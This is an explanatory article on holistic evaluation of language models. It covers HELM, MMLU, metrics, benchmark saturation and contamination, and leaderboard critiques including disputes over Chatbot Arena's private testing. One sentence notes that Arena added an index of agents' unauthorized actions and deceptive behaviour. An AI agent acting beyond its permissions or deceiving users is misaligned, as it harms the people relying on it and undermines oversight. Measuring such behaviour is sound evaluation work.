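# Holistic evaluation of language models: many tasks and metrics instead of one leaderboard score, and what such suites still miss

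## Benchmarks, metrics and leaderboards

In holistic evaluation, evaluators run every language model on many tasks under the same conditions, score each task on several qualities rather than on accuracy alone, and state which uses and qualities the tests leave out. The approach got its name and its fullest form from HELM, a project of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, with results for 30 models. They were reacting to the still common habit of comparing models by a single number in a public table.

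A language model takes a text prompt and produces more text, called the completion. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how the model chooses among these tokens. At zero, it always takes the most probable one; at higher values, it draws at random, so the same prompt can yield different completions. Liang and colleagues treat the rest of the model as a closed box, because outside researchers can often reach a commercial model only by sending it prompts.

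### One question, from item to ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. University students gathered the questions by hand from free sources online, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam.

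Liang and colleagues take their running example from MMLU's anatomy questions. The model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from four options: anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. Homeostasis, option D, is the reference answer, which is the human-written answer that a scorer compares with the model's output. In a summarization test, the reference answer would be a whole summary.

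The question alone makes a poor prompt because a language model continues text, and a plausible continuation of an exam question is another exam question. The evaluator therefore puts the question in a short document. The document opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions, with answers, about anatomy. Next comes a solved question about the pleura (the membrane around the lungs), with its four options and its answer, C. The homeostasis question follows in the same layout, and the prompt ends with "Answer:" so that the natural continuation is a single letter.

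Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, because a few solved examples show the model what to do. The printed illustration has one example, but five is the usual number in both HELM and MMLU. A zero-shot prompt has none. The examples can affect accuracy a good deal. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 43.9% accuracy for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with solved examples and about 37.7% without them. Adaptation is the general term for any procedure that turns a general-purpose model into one that answers test items, and HELM does this by prompting.

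For the anatomy item, Liang and colleagues set the temperature to zero and cap the completion at one token. The item scores 1 if that token is D and 0 otherwise. This rule, called exact match, is about the simplest metric, which is a formula that turns a model's answers into a number measuring one quality.

Hendrycks and colleagues counted whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had the model write out the letter instead, because many newer commercial services do not disclose the probabilities. Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in complete sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with only a single letter.

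One right answer proves little, since guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so the evaluator averages over all the questions in a subject. Liang and colleagues give the example of an exact-match score of 0.571, which means that the model chose the right letter for about 57% of the questions. Each MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions, so the homeostasis question can change the anatomy score by at most one percentage point. It can change the average over all 14,079 test questions by about 0.007 percentage points.

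The last step is the table. In May 2024 Mai and Liang published scores for 25 models on all 57 subjects. These were the top five, all of them long since overtaken:

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.6 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 82.4 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.3 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 78.6 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 77.8 |

Someone still has to decide which questions count. HELM Lite, a smaller leaderboard from the same group, used only five MMLU subjects. Anatomy was not one of them, so the homeostasis question did not affect a model's rank there.

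Human scores help readers interpret such a table. Hendrycks and colleagues found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, got 34.5% of the questions right. They estimated expert performance at about 89.8% by combining the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the real exams with educated guesses where no such data existed.

### Other terms

A suite is a collection of benchmarks that an evaluator runs on every model under common conditions. Liang and colleagues organize one such suite, HELM, by scenario. A scenario is a use on which they test the model, defined by a task, a domain of text and a language. Answering questions about clinical notes in English would be one scenario, and detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt would be another.

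Exact match suits questions with one right answer. For summaries, metrics such as ROUGE count the words and phrases that the output shares with a reference summary. Other metrics measure something besides correctness. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of 100 answers and gets 66 right, it is overconfident by 24 percentage points, about as far off as Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-3 to be in its worst subjects.

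When answers can't be scored by matching a multiple-choice letter or measuring word overlap, many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, is scored this way. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing fine-tuned models, describes a set-up in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini receives the user's request and the model's response, and rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence. The final score is the average over all prompts. LLM judges have their own biases, and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes the method as widely adopted but still under investigation.

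A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, came out in 2024. By early 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the 15 leading models all scored above 87% on it, and little more than four points separated the first from the fifteenth.

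Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation more strictly, with two conditions. The top models' scores must be so close together that statistical error could explain the differences, and they must also be near the benchmark's ceiling, which the paper approximates with the highest recorded score. If the scores are close together but well below any ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant rather than saturated, and the scores of later models may spread out again. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and the paper's index mainly measures how close together the scores are. By that index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. If a benchmark was valid to begin with, saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task.

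Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. If the homeostasis question and its answer were in that data, the model may return D from memory, and its score will then overstate its knowledge of anatomy. A benchmark like MMLU is clearly at risk because its questions came from the open web, where developers also collect training text. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination. Liang and colleagues had detailed information about the training data of only a few of the 30 models they evaluated, and for the rest they could do little more than flag the cases that developers had disclosed.

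Models can also be exposed to a benchmark less directly than through leaked answers. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real, public software projects. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on it increasingly reflect training on those projects' code rather than general programming ability.

### Three kinds of leaderboard

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models. The simplest kind ranks them by one benchmark, as the MMLU table above does. MMLU was used this way for years, and developers quoted their MMLU scores in nearly every model announcement. Stanford HAI reports that the best models now match or exceed MMLU's human baseline. Top models are now compared on harder tests such as MMLU-Pro.

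Another kind ranks models by their average over several benchmarks. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, set the pattern in 2018 by combining several tests of linguistic skill into one overall score. The top models passed human performance within a year. Researchers responded in 2019 with SuperGLUE, which had the same form but harder tasks. Models matched human performance on it about a year later, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount in explaining why they built MMLU. GLUE and SuperGLUE are now of historical interest as ways to rank leading models.

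The Open LLM Leaderboard applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, opened it in 2023 to models that anyone could download, and tested each submission with the same set-up. Its early tests included MMLU, the science questions of ARC, the commonsense questions of HellaSwag, and TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. Sayed and Schuldt say the leaderboard was overhauled because models had caught up with the human baseline on some of these tests. In June 2024 it switched to six harder ones, including MMLU-Pro. It closed in March 2025, when burtenshaw announced its retirement on Hugging Face's site and pointed readers to community-maintained successors. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

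Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, without fixed test items or reference answers. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. A rating system borrowed from chess turns the votes into scores, so a model's standing depends on which rivals it beats. The scores measure what visitors prefer, which may not be what is correct.

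Unlike the averaged leaderboards, Chatbot Arena has grown. Its founders renamed it LMArena when they turned it into a company (Maginative, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*), and it is now called Arena. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. The top models' scores are also close here. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481 points, according to Stanford HAI.

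### The idea of holistic evaluation

All three kinds of leaderboard give each model a single score. Liang and colleagues wanted a fuller description of each model and defined holistic evaluation by three elements.

One element of holistic evaluation is broad coverage with stated omissions. A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone could test, so evaluators should first map the possible scenarios and metrics, then choose a subset and publish what it leaves out. *Language Models are Changing AI*, Stanford's announcement of HELM by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, lists some of HELM's gaps: languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and metrics for how people and models interact.

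HELM also measures seven qualities, including accuracy, calibration and toxicity, on the same 16 core scenarios wherever a metric applies. Most earlier benchmarks scored accuracy and left a quality such as toxicity to a separate test with its own data. Using the same scenarios lets a reader see whether the most accurate model is also well calibrated, or whether its accuracy comes with worse results on another quality.

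The remaining element is common test conditions. As far as possible, every model should be tested on the same scenarios with the same method of adaptation, because otherwise a gap between two scores may come from the prompts rather than the models. Before HELM, models were often not even tested on the same scenarios. For example, the papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters shared no test dataset.

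## Why a single score was judged too little

Researchers had been criticizing single-score leaderboards for several years before HELM appeared. Some of their objections apply to any single score, while others apply only to scores that use a bad formula or leave out something they could have included.

### Different users, different priorities

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) analysed leaderboards using the economic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They modelled both the leaderboard and the practitioner who uses a language model as consumers. They acknowledged that treating a leaderboard this way is odd, but it let them compare the two sets of preferences directly. The leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank, while the practitioner's depends on its accuracy, size, speed, energy use, fairness and performance on unfamiliar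 text.

If a model becomes more accurate without overtaking a rival, its leaderboard rank stays the same, although its users are better off. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, a simple model of word sequences gets 78% on a task, an older kind of neural network gets 81%, and the leader, built on Google's much larger BERT, gets 92%. A lightweight model with about 85% accuracy would suit many users, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. Their paper cites the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most entries were large models with more than 85% accuracy.

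A ranking by accuracy also leaves out the cost of running a model. GPT-3 had the best results on several tests in 2020, but it was no use to anyone without access to it. It was too large for most researchers to reproduce, and they could use it only through a restricted commercial service.

The incentive problem was milder than this suggests, because developers still built cheaper models for users who wanted them, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede. DistilBERT was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding. Liang and colleagues later found that larger models within any one family were both more accurate and more expensive to run, but they found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency across HELM's 30 models. Buyers therefore can't reliably infer a model's cost from its accuracy rank and still need to see it.

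Users weigh these qualities differently, so no shared ranking can suit them all. Each user could still have a single score of their own, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend. They want leaderboards to require figures such as model size and response time, and to let visitors re-rank the models using their own weights. For a group with similar needs, leaderboard operators could estimate the weights by asking, for instance, how much people would pay to cut the response time from 200 milliseconds to 100.

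### What gets lost in an average

GLUE averaged accuracy over several tasks, and later leaderboards averaged it over languages. Santy and Bhattacharya (2021), in *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards*, warn that a few of the tasks or languages can drive such an average. On a translation benchmark with ten languages, for example, a gain of 20 points in one language raises the average by two points, and so does a gain of two points in every language, although speakers of the other nine languages benefit only in the second case.

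Translation also shows how much the desired qualities vary within one task. Santy and Bhattacharya describe four uses:

- On a phone, a translation model has to be small and use little power.
- Live subtitles need speed, and also stability, since viewers struggle to read text that keeps changing.
- In a legal proceeding, the translation must carry the full meaning, and the system should decline to translate when its confidence is low.
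- A professional translator who wants suggestions needs several different ones, quickly.

The paper is a discussion and reports no experiment, but HELM's results illustrate the problem. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, but it scored only 40.8% on a classification task that involved deciding which studies belong in a systematic review. Several other models scored 97.5%, so overall accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for that task.

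Every average loses information, because many different sets of results have the same mean. It loses less when the scores on the parts rise and fall together. A leaderboard can fix this fairly simply by printing the parts beside the average, perhaps with a measure of how evenly a model performs across them. Getting the scores for those parts is harder. Santy and Bhattacharya rate model size and speed as easy to report, but measuring social bias or robustness requires special datasets, and judging fluency often requires human judges. They think this effort is a large part of why popular leaderboards leave such measures out.

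### Qualities tested somewhere else

A separate toxicity dataset such as RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for drawing toxic text out of a model, doesn't measure how often the model is toxic during ordinary tasks such as summarizing the news. Liang and colleagues therefore measured toxicity on the same scenarios as accuracy.

HELM's results only partly support this objection to separate tests. In the core scenarios, toxic output was rare and differed little between models. On RealToxicityPrompts, every model produced toxic text much more often when the prompt was toxic. Testing only the core scenarios would not have shown this, so the separate dataset was still necessary.

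Measuring robustness alongside accuracy on the same task revealed more than accuracy alone. Robustness is the ability to cope with small changes to the input, such as typing errors. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. Such changes reduced its accuracy from 72.6% to 38.9%.

This objection applies to a score that counts only accuracy. A composite score could include toxicity or bias, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that SuperGLUE took account of a test for gender bias. But whoever builds the composite must decide how many points of accuracy offset one toxic answer, and users will disagree about that too.

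### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect on the HotpotQA leaderboard. A HotpotQA system receives a question and passages from ten Wikipedia articles. It must answer the question and pick out the sentences that support its answer as an explanation. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, a score for how closely the answer and the chosen sentences together match those of human annotators.

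Schuff and colleagues tested ten real systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones. One artificial system returned the annotators' own answers and sentences, and another paired the right sentences with random answers. Seventy-five crowdworkers, five per system, each rated the output on 25 questions. They judged, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and how usable the system was.

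The ranking depended heavily on which score was used. A system called S2G-large came fourth among the ten real systems by joint F1 and third by the usability ratings, but last by LocA, which measures whether the answer appears inside the chosen sentences. The annotators' own answers and sentences topped every automatic ranking, yet seven real systems beat them on usability. FE2H on ALBERT was the best real system on all five criteria that the paper compares, although the order below it changed.

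To test whether competition had made joint F1 less reliable, Schuff and colleagues calculated how well it agreed with the human ratings among systems submitted within the same 12 months, and moved this window across about three years of submissions. The agreement fell from moderate to weak, and for some ratings it turned negative. Goodhart's law predicts such a decline, but the evidence is thin because there were only ten systems, which leaves just a few in each window. Agreement would also fall if the later systems were closer together in quality.

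As a remedy, Schuff and colleagues propose ranking systems by several scores without combining them. A system shares first place if no rival does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The evaluator then removes these systems, called the Pareto front, and repeats the process to find second place, and so on. The method needs no weights, but it may barely separate the systems. On the human ratings, eight of the 15 systems tied for first, including the one with random answers and a real system that stood 63rd on the official leaderboard.

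Developers can also raise a score without improving the model. Reiter (2025) recounts that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower results than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had altered the test set-up. Reiter thinks the change was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. Common test conditions would solve this problem without replacing the single score.

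Sometimes a score is misleading because of its formula. Arena's score for steerability, meaning how well an agent responds to correction, used to count only whether the model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

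Over-optimization is harder to fix, because it can affect any published score that developers have reason to care about. Publishing several scores helps if raising one tends to lower another. But developers can still optimize for any one of them, and Schuff and colleagues admit that a developer could rank first in their own scheme by excelling on a single score.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could exploit Chatbot Arena, even though the new prompts its visitors keep writing made it seem fairly safe from over-optimization. They combined records of two million battles, the site's term for head-to-head votes, with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 to find unannounced models.

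Both sides of the dispute that followed had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than commercial rivals. Some of the companies Arena ranks also back it financially, as TechCrunch (2026) pointed out when Arena was worth $1.7 billion.

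The site let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publish only the scores they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

The site computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength. A model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a model twice as strong as its rival should win two votes in three. The site estimates these strengths from a limited number of votes, so chance makes each estimate somewhat too high or too low. If a developer tests many variants and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if all the variants are equally good.

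Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than the expected statistical error, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher of two scores gets a higher rank from that error.

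Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. The paper's simulation originally suggested a gain of 100 points or more. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that this result followed from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It also said that the simulation did not separate picking a lucky score, which is a bias, from picking a better model, which is what a benchmark is for. Arena ran its own simulation with real data from the site and found a bias of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The revised paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the text and about 100 points from ten in a summary box.

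Arena's estimate of the effect of luck alone is more convincing. But 11 points can still matter at the top of the table, where the best models from the first- and third-placed companies were only nine points apart in March 2026.

Picking the better variant can also be harmful, because the variant that wins votes may not be the one released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly released version to the site.

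Developers also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models, and some receive far more of this data than others. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the figure for Reka, a smaller company, never exceeded 3.3%. Private variants brought in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

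Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also disputed the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, putting the share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

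To find out how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples from Arena battles. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts written by visitors to the Arena site. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU to check general knowledge.

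| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Repeated prompts may be part of the explanation, since 7.3% of the site's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Arena objected that Arena-Hard has no human voters and is not the same as Chatbot Arena. In response, the paper cites a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that training on such data can greatly improve results on similar prompts. It doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the live leaderboard, or that the improvement is worthless to people who ask similar questions.

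Chatbot Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that it had almost stopped showing. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that never met, through the opponents they share, but only if the mix of tasks stays the same. In the paper's example, if Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, we can guess how Tom would do against Ronald at chess, but not at tennis. The mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena did change, with the share in languages other than English growing from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift between two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

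### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, limit private variants (to three at a time, for example), retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose match-ups to reduce uncertainty, and list every model it removes.

Arena has adopted some of this. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts and improved the weighting that stops frequently shown models from counting for more. Since September 2025 it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. In the October 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

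The same policy still lets developers test several variants privately, with no stated limit. Arena gives the results only to the developer, along with data from the conversations. Arena has not met the paper's main demand, that no developer should be able to withhold a score.

Arena has also stopped relying on one overall table. In November 2025 it added a leaderboard for expert-level prompts and eight for occupational fields, and in June 2026 it added one for agents. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that the agent leaderboard gained task costs and a Pareto view in August 2026. In October, Arena added an index of unauthorized actions and deceptive behaviour by agents. Each leaderboard still ranks models by a score, but Arena now also shows the best and worst rank that the statistical uncertainty allows.

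### The case for one number

Even critics of leaderboards credit them with achievements. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call them remarkably successful at producing more accurate models, and trace such shared contests back to the 1990s. Santy and Bhattacharya say that competing for a common score drew more people into the field and sped up its progress. In conference slides, Singh and colleagues say that large-scale voting by users can provide a valuable signal if done properly. A shared target lets separate teams see whether a new idea works, which would be harder if each team could pick the metric on which it scored best.

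A single score is also easy to read. HELM's first release reported up to 98 combinations of scenario and metric for each of 30 models, or nearly 3,000 numbers. Few readers would read them all, and those who did would still need a way to weigh them. Without a weighting, they could end up with an eight-way tie like the one on HotpotQA.

Buyers usually have to settle on one model for a job, so they must trade accuracy against cost and speed, even if they never state how much each matters. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues at the software company EPAM Systems assume that a team will use general leaderboards to draw up a shortlist and then test those models in its own application. Their trials support this further test, since the same configuration change improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points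 in another and made no difference in a third.

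## Choosing what to test and how to prompt the model

Anyone who replaces one score with many has to decide which tests to use. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues counted 405 datasets in the papers on major language models. HELM's designers started by mapping out what people might ask a language model to do, rather than from existing datasets, and then picked the parts they had the resources to test.

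### From conference tracks to 16 scenarios

Liang and colleagues began by listing the standard tasks in each track, or subject area, of the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major conference on language processing. Under dialogue, they listed casual chat and task-oriented conversation, and under syntax, tasks such as labelling parts of speech. A few tracks, including the one on interpreting models, had no standard tasks. They admit that deciding which tasks were standard was partly subjective.

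"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" next describes the text's domain, which covers what kind of text it is (news, fiction, social media), when it was written, and who wrote it or whom it is about. Language completes the description of a scenario.

Nobody could test every combination of task, domain and variety of English, so Liang and colleagues tried to cover each of the three separately, knowing they might miss combinations that matter, such as detecting toxicity in text by members of marginalized groups.

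Liang and colleagues then cut the list of tasks. They removed those that didn't suit models built for English text, such as image captioning and translation, and left dialogue to a companion study because it is interactive. They kept only the tasks that users face directly. They dropped sentence parsing and the tagging of names, since these mostly serve as steps inside other software. Five tasks remained, and they added a sixth, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many small sorting jobs that have no research tradition of their own, such as routing bank customers' queries.

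The last step was to find datasets for the six tasks, which produced the 16 core scenarios:

| Task | Core scenarios |
|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions with the relevant passage, NaturalQuestions without it, NarrativeQA, QuAC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU, BoolQ |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (regular), MS MARCO (TREC) |
| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB |
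| Toxicity detection | CivilComments |
| Miscellaneous text classification | RAFT |

Liang and colleagues made several of these choices for practical reasons. They had the engineering time for only one sentiment dataset, and chose IMDB's film reviews because other researchers had already written altered versions that HELM could use to test robustness. They chose CivilComments, a set of comments on news sites, because its labels record which social groups each comment mentions. Both summarization datasets consist of news articles, and nine of the 16 scenarios are question answering, so the core is less varied than six tasks might suggest.

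Another 26 scenarios isolate particular skills and risks. Liang and colleagues call these targeted evaluations and sort them into seven groups:

| Group | Targeted scenarios |
|---|---|
| Language | WikiText-103 and The Pile (predicting general text), TwitterAAE (African American and White English), ICE (national varieties of English), BLiMP (grammar) |
| Knowledge | WikiFact (completing single facts) |
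| Reasoning | Puzzles in abstract symbols, puzzles in plain language, finding a rule that links numbers, Dyck (closing nested brackets), bAbI (tracking objects in short stories), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval and APPS (programming), LegalSupport (choosing the court case that best supports an argument), LSAT (law school admission), matching database records, filling in missing data |
| Copyright | Reproducing books, reproducing Linux source code |
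| Disinformation | Headlines for a given thesis, posts that set social groups against each other |
| Bias | BBQ |
| Toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, BOLD |

BIG-bench, another large suite from 2022, instead consists of tasks that contributors proposed. Its organizers did not first map out what it should cover. Bommasani and colleagues group it with SuperGLUE as a suite that lists its scenarios, and argue that only a wider taxonomy makes explicit what such a list leaves out.

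The taxonomy of tasks also had gaps because it was based on the topics of a research conference, and companies were already selling language models for uses that researchers had hardly studied. Liang and colleagues concede that nobody can list every task in advance, because people think of some tasks only once the technology exists. An open call for tasks has an advantage here because contributors can submit tasks that don't fit the taxonomy.

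HELM's choice of scenarios has also dated quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the nine tests in the company's current index, which fall into four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The model can use tools in six of them. None of the nine tests is among HELM's 16 core scenarios.

### What common conditions changed

Liang and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations of more than 40 models. On average, a model had results for 17.9% of the core scenarios, even after they pooled results from different papers. They found no public results for some models, including Cohere's largest and Yandex's YaLM. HELM's own runs raised the average to 96.0% and allowed a direct comparison of T5 and the early Anthropic model, whose original papers had no dataset in common. Technical problems explain most of the missing 4%. For example, five models didn't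 supply the probabilities that some scenarios need.

Even when models had been tested on the same dataset, their scores weren't always comparable. In HellaSwag, for example, a model has to pick the sensible continuation of a short passage. T5's published result came from a model with extra training for the task, while GPT-3's came from prompting alone.

### Five examples and plain wording

HELM prompted every model the same way, with up to five solved examples. It took that number from the original GPT-3 paper, which chose new examples for each test item, but HELM used the same examples for every item in a test. Liang and colleagues thought this was closer to the situation of a user who has only a few examples. For classification tasks, they made sure the examples covered the most common categories.

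They ran each test three times with different examples in the prompt to see how much the choice mattered. It usually mattered little. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst run was under three percentage points. On NaturalQuestions with the passage supplied, however, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets of examples, on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. Going from no examples to one clearly improved results on almost everything except news summaries, but adding more brought no consistent gain.

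Liang and colleagues deliberately kept the wording plain. They treated a prompt as something an ordinary user might type, and hoped to push developers towards models that respond well to direct requests. But in 2022, a plain prompt that worked well for one model could work badly for another. With one variant of the prompt, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions with the passage included, while BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, fell from around 60% to 8.5%.

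The layout of multiple-choice questions made an even larger difference. In the joint layout, which HELM used for the anatomy question, the prompt lists all the options and the model answers with a letter. In the separate layout, the evaluator appends each option to the question separately and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. A calibrated version also corrects for how probable each option is by itself, so that a phrase doesn't win just because it is common.

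On HellaSwag, Meta's OPT (175B) scored 79.1% with the separate layout, 54.8% with the calibrated version and 30.2% with the joint layout. The 79.1% made it one of the most accurate models on that test, while 30.2% is close to guessing. HellaSwag's options are continuations of a text, so it makes sense that scoring each one as a continuation works best. All six models in this comparison did best with the separate layout and worst with the joint one, so a poor choice of layout would have lowered all their scores.

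OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, is more troubling, because there the models disagreed:

| Layout on OpenBookQA | OPT (175B), % | Anthropic's 52B model, % |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, calibrated | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Separate | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| Joint | 30.9 | 69.6 |

The gap between OPT and Anthropic's model depends on the layout, and no choice of layout obviously gives the true one. OPT is slightly ahead with either separate layout but trails by almost 39 points with the joint layout. If each model gets its best layout, Anthropic's model leads by 11 points.

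Later experiments found similar effects with other models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Sclar and colleagues in which small format changes moved the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points but the median was only 6.4, so the extreme cases are not typical. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that reordering the examples can also cause large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model often doesn't carry over to another.

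### Right answers in the wrong format

Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that changing the option labels from letters to numbers on the ARC science questions completely reversed the ranking of four open models. Many evaluators use a fixed rule to extract the answer from the output, and the rule can miss a correct answer in an unexpected layout. When an LLM judge marked the answers instead, the agreement between rankings under different prompts rose from 0.31 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is a large change, although the ranking covers only four models.

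HELM's designers met the same problem when chat assistants replaced plain text-completion models. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues explain that assistants tend to give wordy answers and ignore the format of the solved examples, even when told to copy it. For tasks with written answers, they therefore added instructions to the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, telling the models to study the examples, work out the pattern and follow the format. This helped, but a model could still lose marks on a correct answer for being too wordy.

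They defend this strictness by arguing that a program, unlike a human reader, may be unable to use an answer in the wrong format. That is a fair point, especially for agents, but the score then combines answering correctly with following the format, and a buyer might want to see these separately. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 overall, which Liang, Mai and colleagues attribute to its weaker instruction-following, yet it had the best score on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. A hospital that planned to have doctors read the answers would have learned little from the overall ranking.

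The wrapper also meant that HELM Lite no longer gave every model exactly the same prompt. The prompts were still generic, though, whereas developers write custom prompts for their own models, have them reason step by step, or sample several answers and take the most common. Liang, Mai and colleagues suggest this is one reason some of HELM Lite's scores are lower than those the developers report, but they couldn't be sure because developers often don't publish their prompts.

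### Are identical prompts fair?

Liang and colleagues raised this doubt about HELM themselves. They gave five examples to T0++, an open model designed to work without any, and they tested T5, which was not designed to follow prompts. They suggested that developers declare how evaluators should test each model.

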